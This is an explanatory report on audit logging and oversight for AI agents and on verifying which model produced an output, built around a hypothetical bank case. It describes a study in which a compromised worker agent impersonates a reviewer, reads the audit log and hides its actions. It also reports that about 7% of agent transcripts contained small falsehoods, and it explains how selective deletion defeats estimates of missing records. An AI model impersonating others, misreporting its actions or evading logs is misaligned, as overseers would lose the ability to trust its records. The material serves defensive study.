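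Investigators can use a complete outside copy to identify and restore corrupted records. In March 2022 the operators of a certificate log run for Let's Encrypt, a free certification authority, found 3,483 entries that seemed to be out of order. *Oak 2022* reports that they compared these with a copy that Google kept, identified 370 as corrupted and retrieved the correct data for all of them. A witness with only the root could have shown that something was wrong but could not have supplied the correct data. The bank should keep a full second copy under a different administrator, subject to customers' rights to have their data erased. If a check fails, the bank should preserve both copies before anyone attempts a repair.

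### Comparing the constructions

In the table, t is the number of witness signatures that readers require and n is the total number of witnesses.

| Construction | What it detects | Who must be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain held only by the operator | Edits by someone who does not recompute the later hashes | The operator | One hash per record; a full check rereads the log |
| Hash chain with its latest hash held outside | Any edit, deletion or reordering of records up to that hash | Whoever holds the outside copy | 32 bytes per copy; a full check still rereads the log |
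| Merkle tree with signed checkpoints held outside | The same changes, and split views if readers compare checkpoints | At least one reader who keeps checkpoints and asks for proofs | One signature per checkpoint; up to 640 bytes per inclusion proof for a million records |
| Forward-secure keys with a running tag | Edits to records from before a break-in, and removal of the newest of them | The log server until the break-in, and the holder of the first key | One keyed hash and one key change per record |
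| Outside timestamps | Records that someone created later and backdated | The timestamp authority | One request per checkpoint |
| Witness signatures | Deleted history and split views, before readers accept a checkpoint | Enough witnesses that fewer than 2t − n would sign conflicting versions | Several independent services, and a short wait for signatures |
| Root on a public blockchain | Backdating, and later changes to a published root | Most of the network's computing power, in Bitcoin's case | A fee and a wait for each root; readers must know where to look |

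## Keeping false and missing entries out of the log

The log can still contain false entries even if witnesses hold the bank's checkpoints, so that Carl can't rewrite an old record unnoticed. If the approval tool lets its users type the approver's name, an engineer who is tired of waiting can type "Ben". The program then hashes that record and includes it in the next checkpoint, which makes any later change to the false name as detectable as a change to a true one.

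### The wrong name in a sound log

Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, measured how easily false names get into the log. They had built Connexin, a clinical research system in which several AI agents share the work. Each agent runs on its own network in a container, a closed-off part of the computer. Every message between agents must pass through a relay, which checks who may send what to whom and logs each decision.

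Connexin includes a worker agent, a reviewer agent, and a gateway for outside requests. It had passed its own tests, which checked that it worked as designed. Alzahrani and Alaskar then studied what an attacker could do after taking over the worker. They derived twelve attacks from four governance requirements and ran each one 100 times, first on the original system and then on a hardened version.

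| Requirement | Attacks | Successes, original | Successes, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Connect directly to the reviewer or the gateway; send messages that the rules forbid | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attribution | Impersonate the reviewer; resend an old request; send a request without credentials | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Non-interference | Read the gateway's messages; mark them as handled | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
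| Protected oversight | Read the audit log; connect to the internet | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The original system issued no credentials to agents, so the attack without credentials applied only to the hardened one.

The relay enforced its routing rules, but it accepted whatever sender name a message carried. All 100 impersonations therefore entered the log under the reviewer's name. When the worker marked the gateway's messages as handled, the log recorded ordinary acknowledgements without identifying who made them, and it recorded nothing when the worker read the messages. An investigator relying on this log would have examined the reviewer's model, prompt and data rather than the worker's. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered a record after the relay wrote it.

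In the hardened version, each agent has its own secret token, and the relay rejects a message if the token doesn't belong to the stated sender. Each request also carries a timestamp and a single-use number so that an attacker can't resend an old request. Only the owner of a mailbox can read it, only the operator can read the log, and the containers have no route to the internet. These changes to the relay took about 80 lines of Python.

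The security checks slowed the relay only slightly. For a small message, the original relay added a median of 0.29 milliseconds compared with sending it directly, and the hardened relay added 0.53. With 16 simultaneous senders, the relay's throughput fell by 8%, from 706 to 651 messages per second. The agents collected their messages only every half second, which delayed delivery far more than the security checks did.

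The test used a scripted attacker and two agents on one machine, with no language model. The results therefore show what a compromised agent could do, but they don't measure how often a real model would try it. Repeating the test 100 times adds less evidence than it seems to, because a script that gets past a fixed rule once will usually get past it again. Someone who can read the relay's memory or traffic could steal a token, and a compromised worker can still send a false result under its own name.

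The bank should therefore remove the name field from the approval tool and take the approver's identity from the login. If the claimed identity differs from the authenticated one, the log should record both, as the hardened relay does, because a mismatch is a good reason to investigate.

### A recorder and keys out of reach

If an agent writes the only record of its own actions, whoever controls the agent also controls the record. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, judged that roughly 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated contained small falsehoods (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

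The bank should therefore run the recorder as a separate program, under an account the agent cannot use, and place it where the action takes effect. When an agent asks an archive to delete a file, for example, a recorder in the archive can confirm that the file was deleted, but the agent can report only that it asked.

The recorder needs its own signing key. If the agent could use that key, it could sign false entries. If the recorder shared a key with the policy gate, anyone who took over the recorder could forge approvals too. A hardware security module, which signs data without revealing the key, makes the key much harder to copy. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), a draft internet specification that expired in September, requires such a device at the highest of its three levels. The device will still sign whatever an authorized program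 sends it, so an intruder who controls the recorder can get false entries signed until somebody removes the intruder.

An auditor checks those signatures with the matching public key, which should not come from Carl. Otherwise, he could create a new key pair, sign a rewritten log and give the auditor the new public key. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore wants auditors to check a log against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds.

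The bank must also keep old public keys for as long as anyone may need to check old signatures. Yamakawa's draft requires keeping them for at least one, three or seven years after a key's last use, depending on the level. At each level, this is longer than the period set for the records themselves.

### Matching every request to an outcome

Logs often omit the requests a system refused, though refusals can be an investigator's first sign of an attack. Without a record of them, outsiders can't tell whether a provider's safeguards ever stopped anything.

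Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a format for recording them. The system must log each request before any safety check begins, so it can't wait for the result and then log only the convenient cases. Later it logs one outcome that refers back to the request. The totals should then agree:

requests = answers + refusals + errors

Suppose the mortgage assistant's log for one day has 20,000 requests, 19,640 answers, 310 refusals and 47 errors. The outcomes add up to 19,997, so at least three requests have no outcome. The auditor should match individual records as well as totals, because a request with two outcomes and a request with none would cancel out in the totals.

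Some requests will still be in progress when the auditor looks. Yamakawa's draft, which uses the same equation, allows a grace period of up to five minutes, after which the system may write a timeout record. That record makes the totals agree without showing whether the customer received an answer, so the auditor should count timeouts separately. A sudden rise in timeouts could mean outcomes are going missing.

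Yamakawa calls the equation a mathematical guarantee that prevents selective logging. That claim is too strong. If Carl deletes a request together with its outcome, both sides of the equation fall by one and it still balances. A request that never reached the log doesn't appear on either side. Kamimura, whose organisation also appears on Yamakawa's draft, acknowledges both problems. The October revision of Kamimura's draft dropped the claim that early logging "prevents" selective records.

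The record count in an outside checkpoint exposes deleted pairs, unless Carl removes them before the checkpoint. No one has shown how well the format works in practice. In October, Kamimura knew of no outside implementation, and no court, regulator or auditor had accepted evidence in this form.

### Sequence numbers and lost writes

A sequence number can expose a record that went missing on its way to the log. Suppose the bank's gateway numbers each request as it arrives. If the log contains requests 8,840 and 8,842 but not 8,841, somebody should look for the missing record. The recorder must not assign these numbers, because it would number only the records it wrote and leave no gaps.

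No attacker is needed for records to disappear. In Jing's agent system, several programs wrote to one log file. When Jing ran the benchmark one case at a time, the log contained every step. With simultaneous writers, many records vanished:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also produced 12 torn lines, which contained only part of a record. The software that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

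The fix locks the file so that only one program can write at a time, writes each record in a single operation, and forces it onto the disk before continuing. With the fix, no records were lost with up to eight writers, in five repetitions for each number of writers tested, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The bank would probably accept that delay for a deletion or a payment, since up to a third of the records were lost in this test without the fix.

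Counters cannot reveal every missing record. If the newest records are missing, no later number reveals the gap, and an action that bypasses the gateway never gets a number. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a method that used gaps in the numbering to estimate the total number of actions, with a 95% margin of error. When the simulation removed records one at a time, the true total fell within the margin in 94.4% of trials. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the total fell within the margin in only 0.2% of trials.

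### Comparing logs that different parties keep

A second log can reveal an action that the first one missed. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders states that "a person approves every external email". To make the claim testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March and requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

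Three systems keep the relevant records. The agent logs what it tried to send, an authorization server logs the approvals people gave, and the mail gateway logs what left the firm.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names an approval | Contains a matching approval | Delivered | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Shows only a confirmation in the chat window | Contains no approval | Delivered | Broke the policy |
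| tx-31 | Names no approval | Lost for that hour | – | Undecidable |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim if the authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, a valid approval might be missing from the log. To support the claim, an auditor would have to account for every email in the gateway's log.

The firm has to check each log against the other. A delivery missing from the agent's log suggests that the agent failed to record it. An email in the agent's log that the gateway never delivered may be a failed attempt or a false entry. Neither check will find an email that left by a route with no log, so the firm also has to block such routes.

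The logs also need separate administrators and sources. If the bank's agent supplies the text for both its own log and the archive's, the two records can match even if the text is false.

### Estimating what no log recorded

When several logs are incomplete, their overlap can indicate how many actions all of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the agent's log and the archive's list of missing files together show 460 deletions: 300 appear in both, 100 only in the agent's log and 60 only in the archive's list. The estimated number in neither is

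100 × 60 / 300 = 20

The agent's log contains 300 of the archive's 360 deletions, or five in six. If the log caught the same share of all deletions, its 400 entries are five-sixths of a total of 480, which is 20 more than the 460 distinct deletions in the two records.

Theodoro tested a version of this method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly killing and restarting the programs that carried the logs. The true total fell within the margin of error in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. If those count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, too few to show that it met its 90% target.

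The estimate depended on comparing the agents' activity logs with the final state of the system, such as which files existed at the end. With the activity logs alone, the estimate's margin contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same outages had removed records from both logs, so the overlap between them was little help in estimating what was missing from both.

Theodoro gives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

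1. No trusted counter covers every action. If one does, the bank should use that.
2. Records of the same action can be matched exactly, usually by an identifier that the model can't alter.
3. At least two logs list each action separately, whichever route it takes, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind, such as the final state of the files.
5. Actions that the other logs lose are as visible in that source as the rest.
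6. The margin of error allows for losing many consecutive records.

The estimate can be wrong with no visible sign that a condition has failed. In one simulation, the logs lost 20% more records of the actions that the final state could not show. The true total then fell within the margin in only 18.7% of trials, although the margin looked almost normal. An attacker would create this situation by removing only the records of actions that leave no other trace. The live test included no attacker, so the method is better suited to estimating accidental losses.

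### Stopping or continuing when the log fails

The log's disk will eventually fill up or its database will crash. The bank must decide in advance whether its assistant and agent will then stop (failing closed) or continue without a complete record (failing open).

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy gate that saves each decision to a database before returning it to the agent. If the save fails, the gate returns an error. Depending on how it was configured, the software that runs the agent's tools then either refuses the action, or carries it out and saves a gap marker, a local note that the action ran without a recorded decision.

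Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure, including database crashes, network breaks and a full disk. Over 70 runs, some without a failure, a separate checker compared 155,946 requests with the log. It found that every decision the gate had returned was in the log exactly once.

To confirm that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database reported a record as saved before it had reached the disk. In five crashes, seven decisions disappeared after the gate had returned them. The hash chains still passed every check because they had lost only their newest entries. An operator who relaxes this setting for speed therefore gives up the guarantee that returned decisions stay in the log, and can lose them without failing a hash-chain check.

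The strict design had the opposite problem, because its log contained decisions that the agent received late or not at all. In 287 cases the gate recorded a decision but no answer arrived, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software would normally have stopped waiting, which is two seconds. A recorded approval therefore doesn't prove that the action took place. The executor has to record the outcome separately afterwards, which is another reason to log requests and outcomes in pairs.

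A gate that fails closed turns users away during an outage. When Shaw killed the database for 20 seconds of each 75-second run, the gate refused about a quarter of all requests. At the bank, a half-hour failure would turn away about 400 conversations. Saving first also limits speed, since each record in a chain has to wait for the one before it. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second while keeping 99% of delays under half a second. That is enough for an assistant with one conversation every four seconds, but it could hold back a company with thousands of busy agents. The rate drops further when the database is far from the gate. Adding 100 milliseconds to each exchange between them cut it to about one decision per second.

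Shaw wrote both the gate and the checker, tested only accidental failures, and did not test a power cut. Shaw also assumed that every action passed through the gate.

If the agent fails closed, an attacker can shut it down by filling the log's disk. If it fails open, the attacker can disable the log and then act without a full record. Gap markers reduce the second danger, but they depend on the agent's own machine, which the attacker may control. The bank should therefore choose between failing closed and failing open for each kind of action, based on whether a lost service or an unexplained action would do more harm.

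| Action | If the log fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give the branch's opening hours | Continue and save a gap marker | A wrong answer does little harm |
| Answer a question about a customer's mortgage | Pass the customer to Farid | The customer may act on the answer and complain months later |
| Delete a file or make a payment | Stop | The bank may be unable to undo it or explain it |
| Switch off a faulty model | Continue and write the record afterwards | Waiting for the log would prolong the harm |

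The software should apply this table automatically. An engineer deciding during an outage will be under pressure to restore the service, and the log that would normally record the decision will be down. Shaw's product fails open unless the customer changes the setting, so a bank that kept the default would have its agent deleting files throughout the outage.

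## Proving which model produced an output

Record R3 attributes the incorrect mortgage advice to configuration c8f7…, and the case against Ben depends on that entry. The hash chain shows that nobody has changed R3 since the bank's server wrote it, but not that the server recorded the right configuration. If the server copied the digest from a settings file while an older prompt was still in memory, the log preserves that mistake, and the customer has to trust the bank that this didn't happen.

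The bank depends in the same way on any vendor that runs a model for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that charges for a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but answers with one of 70 billion. The provider could also use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is cheaper to run. It might divert requests to a less busy model at peak times without meaning to cheat.

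Some mismatches are simply faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic took weeks to notice a bug that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely words. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Even perfect evidence that c8f7… wrote the advice would not show that the advice was sound. The customer still couldn't afford the mortgage.

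A watermark would show even less. It is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a text, usually by slightly favouring certain words, so that someone who knows the pattern can recognise the text later. Cai and colleagues point out that several models may share one watermark. A watermark also doesn't record who authorized the model.

### Signed receipts

The cheapest evidence is a receipt that the bank signs and sends with each answer:

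receipt = Sign(H(n, question), H(n, answer), D, time, record number)

D is the configuration digest, and n is a random number that the bank sends to the customer separately. Without n, an outsider who obtained the receipt could guess a short answer such as "yes", hash it and see whether it matched.

Before it issues any receipts, the bank publishes its public key and gives the regulator a list of approved digests. The customer, or an expert acting for her, recomputes the two hashes from her own copy of the conversation, checks the signature and asks the regulator whether D is on the list. A signature takes well under a millisecond to make and typically adds 64 bytes.

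The receipt commits the bank to a claim about which model answered, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. If the bank later tells a court that 91d3… gave the answer, the customer can produce a signed statement naming c8f7…. The receipt also prevents her from passing off an invented answer as the bank's. But the signing program accepts whatever digest the server reports, so a bank that ran a cheaper model could sign the expensive model's digest every time. Small accidental changes to the text can also stop the customer's copy from matching a genuine receipt. For example, if her phone removes a line break when she saves the conversation, her copy will have a different hash.

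### Remote attestation

Remote attestation takes the digest from the processor instead of from the operator. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator. A phone can check such a server before sending it a question:

1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area. This hash is called the measurement.
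2. The phone sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and a public key that the protected software has generated.
3. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks for the measurement in a public log of permitted software.
4. If the measurement is there, the phone encrypts the question with the public key, so that only the measured software can read it.

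The phone needs the log in step 3 to interpret the measurement, because a hash alone doesn't show what the software does. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* cautions that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. The log does stop an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards.

*Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind that Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public append-only log. Apple protects the model files with the same integrity mechanism as the code, and its staff have no remote login to the servers. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related update comes out first, so software may already be answering requests for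 up to 90 days before researchers can inspect it.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

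Google's own service, Private AI Compute, gave outsiders less to check when it launched in November 2025. Google initially relied on a design review by an external auditor, NCC Group, which concluded that Google had limited the exposure of user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so" (The Hacker News, *Google Launches Private AI Compute*, 2025). Such a limit protects users from a rogue employee but not from the company. By September 2026, Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software, which users' devices will be able to check, according to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026).

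Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that when a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of messages, the app checks the server's measurement against a log kept by a third party. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies the third party as Cloudflare and says the log also contains hashes of the model's prompts. The bank would need similar hashes, because a measurement that covered only the serving code would have missed Ana's edit.

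All three designs are mainly meant to keep users' data private, and Apple deletes that data once it has answered. The phone can check which software it is connected to, but nobody keeps evidence for a complaint made in August. The bank could provide such evidence by having the protected software sign each receipt with the key from step 2. The customer would keep the receipt with the processor's report. Anyone recording a false digest would then have to attack the protected software or the chip, instead of changing one line in a settings file.

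### Where attestation fails

The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that several concerned data that the server used but the measurement did not cover. An insider could have used such data to change what the server did without failing attestation. The attestation reports also lacked the phone's random number, so an attacker who broke into a server once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four, and the remaining eight were minor or informational.

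The hardware also has weaknesses. Researchers have extracted secrets from older versions of the protective firmware, and some attacks work if the attacker has physical access to the processor. The operator usually has that access because the machine is in its building, yet attestation is meant to remove the need to trust the operator. NCC Group (2025) wrote that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies behind Meta's guarantees "have imperfect track records". It added that full transparency would require every file to be open-source and covered by attestation.

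The protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA processor with and without it. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one), and the first token took 9% longer to arrive. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, throughput fell by 3% and the first token took 16% longer.

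### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fits only one set of them. For each answer it then proves a statement of this form:

there are weights W such that commit(W) = C and model(W, question) = answer

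The verifier needs the published commitment C, the question, the answer and the proof, but doesn't need a special chip or a copy of the model. If the provider keeps its system prompt secret, it has to commit to the prompt as well.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits the calculation by layer, the stages that process the model's input in turn. The provider commits to each layer's output and proves that each layer correctly turned one committed value into the next. Separate machines can work on different layers at once, and each layer's proofs total about 6.9 kilobytes in the small models tested. The verifier checks all the proofs and confirms that the commitment to the weights matches the model's announced identity.

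Proving that a model produced an output takes far longer than producing the output. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang's zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early proof system for large models. Karvonen and colleagues report that, on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, it needed 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the 803 seconds as the time to validate a proof. Karvonen's reading fits better with *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify on the 7-billion-parameter version.

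Both 2025 papers multiply zkLLM's times by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days plus 18 days for one long answer. This estimate is too high if the provider commits to its weights once and then proves a single pass over the finished text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, timed proofs of such passes over 512 tokens. The proofs took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, but they covered only some of the model's operations.

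At 130.6 seconds each, proofs for the assistant's 20,000 daily conversations would take about 30 machines running around the clock. Proving times vary greatly between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a time of 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, on a CPU using 32 threads.

The bank might do better to prove only disputed answers, since only the commitment has to exist beforehand. A proof for R3 would then take minutes. But these systems require a version of the model rewritten in exact arithmetic, which Ong and colleagues say reduces its quality and rules out the fastest serving software. If the bank answered the customer with the normal version, the rewritten one may give a different answer, and the bank then couldn't prove the answer it gave.

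*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The provider commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the commitment. Verification takes 12 milliseconds. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it exposes some of the weights. Any single check could also miss cheating outside the revealed path.

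### Re-running the model

Someone who has the approved weights can rerun the prompt and compare the outputs. Identical text would be strong evidence, but separate runs of the same model seldom produce it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to two models, both through several commercial services and on their own copies, always taking the most likely token to avoid random sampling. None of the outputs matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite another test in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers.

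The cause is the rounding described earlier, which can change one token and so alter the rest of the answer. A verifier can stop such changes from spreading by feeding the provider's finished answer into the model and checking each token in its original context. This is also three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

Random sampling adds a further difference, which Karvonen and colleagues remove with a shared seed. Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

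total = score + temperature × noise

With the same seed, the provider and the verifier use the same noise, so any disagreement must come from the scores. The values below are invented and assume a temperature of 1.

| Next word | Verifier's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 2.00 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
| tracker | 1.90 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| cheapest | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The verifier expects "fixed". If the provider's answer has "tracker", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "cheapest", the gap is 1.91, and the provider probably used a different model or different settings. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the evidence is the size and number of the few gaps.

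### Setting the error rates

The verifier has to decide how large an average gap is suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues ran approved configurations on different processors and software to see how much the results varied, and then ran altered configurations, collecting about a million tokens from each. They judged their test by how well it distinguished altered configurations from approved ones while wrongly flagging at most 1% of approved batches.

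With 300 tokens, the method detected a model quantized to four bits almost perfectly. Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory was harder and typically required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard score did not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from mixed hardware, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps did.

At a 1% error rate, a bank that checks 100 batches a day from an honest vendor should expect one false alarm daily. Testing a second batch would cut the rate to one in 10,000 if the errors were independent, but an unfamiliar processor will produce the same deviation both times. Some honest software also deviates widely. One widely used program deviated about as much as the reduced-precision memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. How much deviation to accept is therefore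 partly a matter for the contract.

The method requires the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling procedure. Customers can use it on open models, and developers can use it on their own servers, but customers of closed models can't. A verifier without the seed can ask for answers at temperature zero, where there is no noise, but a dishonest provider could recognise those requests and send only them to the real model.

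### Fingerprints of the calculation

In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider saves evidence while the model generates its answer. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and encodes them in a 258-byte fingerprint. The fingerprints for a 500-token answer, including one for the prompt, take up 4.4 kilobytes, and those for a day of the bank's conversations take up 88 megabytes. The verifier later runs the approved model over the text and compares its values with the saved ones.

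The comparison allows for rounding differences. Between honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude. At least 67 differed when the system prompt was altered, and at least 125 when another model was used. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 differing values and reported no false positives or false negatives. However, they chose that limit after studying the same error figures, so their result is weak evidence that it would work on unfamiliar hardware. They also expected slightly retrained models and minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect. Ana's edit removed only one line, so the comparison might miss it.

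Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint compresses all of a layer's values with a random projection that both sides know. It detected four-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A provider can cheat both fingerprints by writing the answer with a small model and then running the large one over the finished text to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this costs as much as using the large model honestly. But by their own figures, reading a finished text is several times faster than generating it, so the provider could still save money. Also checking the tokens against a shared seed closes most of this loophole, because the small model's words would rarely match those the large model would have chosen.

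### Testing a closed model from its text

A customer without the weights or any internal values can only compare texts. Cai and colleagues found that the available tests mostly failed on subtle substitutions:

- Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy were right 49% to 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. In earlier work the same approach had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time.
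- Asking a model its name revealed at best the family it belonged to, and a system prompt could make it give a false one.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. On a standard knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of many answers lost its power when the provider substituted only a fifth of them. It then raised the alarm about as often as it would have for an honest provider.

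Newer tests do better against large substitutions. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used 80 samples and flagged 78% of cases in which a different base model gave all the answers. It flagged only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the provider kept the model and changed how much it reasoned before answering, so accusing a provider of substitution based on this test alone could be unfair.

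*API-TAIL* (2026) explains why the problem is hard even with a copy of the weights. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, word penalties and default prompts, usually without documenting them. A dishonest provider can save money by substituting another model's answers for a small share of the total, while most answers still come from the right model. If the bank could check individual answers with certainty, checking 60 at random would give it a 95% chance of catching a vendor that substituted 5% of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Tests on text alone don't provide that certainty for a single answer, and the complaint in R4 is about a single answer.

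### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Fixed in advance | What the verifier checks | Whom the verifier trusts | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The operator's public key and the approved digests | The signature, and the hashes of the question and answer | The operator, to report the true digest | About 64 bytes and under a millisecond | The operator signs a false digest |
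| Attestation with a public log, plus a receipt from the attested key | The measurements of permitted software | The processor's report, the log entry and the receipt | The chip makers, and whoever inspects the software | 3% to 15% of throughput in one test | Unmeasured data, flawed firmware or physical attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | The proof, against the commitment, question and answer | The mathematics and the proof software | About two minutes for 512 tokens at 13 billion parameters, with partial coverage | The operator served a version that the proof doesn't cover |
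| Re-run with a shared seed | The weights, settings and seed | The gaps between expected and actual tokens | Whoever holds the reference model and calibrates the test | One pass over each sampled answer | Small changes look like rounding |
| Fingerprint of internal values | The weights; the provider saves fingerprints as it answers | The same values, recomputed from the text | Whoever holds the reference model | 258 bytes per 32 tokens with TOPLOC, plus one pass | A small model writes the text and the real one only reads it |
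| Test on text alone | Sample answers from the expected model | Statistical differences between many texts | Whoever supplied the samples | Dozens of queries or more | Partial substitution, quantization and honest changes of settings |

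## Legal duties to keep logs, privacy limits and outside access

Anyone investigating the wrong mortgage advice needs surviving records and permission to read them. The law can require the bank to keep a log, give the customer a right to have her part of it erased, and let a court or regulator read what remains.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for high-risk systems. It identifies these partly through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, and Annex I, which lists product safety laws such as those for medical devices. If the bank operated in the EU, an assistant that only explained its mortgages would probably not be high-risk, while one that assessed whether a customer could afford a loan probably would be. The classification depends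 on the provider's intended use, as shown by its instructions and advertising, so one unwanted recommendation would not by itself change it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduce the wording behind this table:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
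| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs it controls for the same minimum; monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it may present a risk |

Under Article 12, the log must help people identify risks and unplanned substantial modifications, and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The bank would therefore have to decide for itself whether its log needs a configuration digest or the text of each answer.

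Six months is short for a case like Ben's. Suppose the bank deleted every record after six months, and the customer complained on 1 October instead of 3 August. The bank would still have R3, her conversation of 20 May, but on 2 September it would have deleted R1, which contains Hana's condition against recommending a mortgage. The bank should therefore keep each approval for as long as the approved configuration is in use, plus the time customers have to complain.

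Other rules may require longer periods. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Under Article 18 of the Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. This documentation must describe relevant changes to the system, but not necessarily who approved each one.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. It took effect six days before the duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

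Even then, many older systems will be exempt. If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launched its assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without any logging duty under the Act. If a regulator later argued that a new model or prompt was a significant change, the best evidence would be the bank's configuration history, which the Act would not have required it to log.

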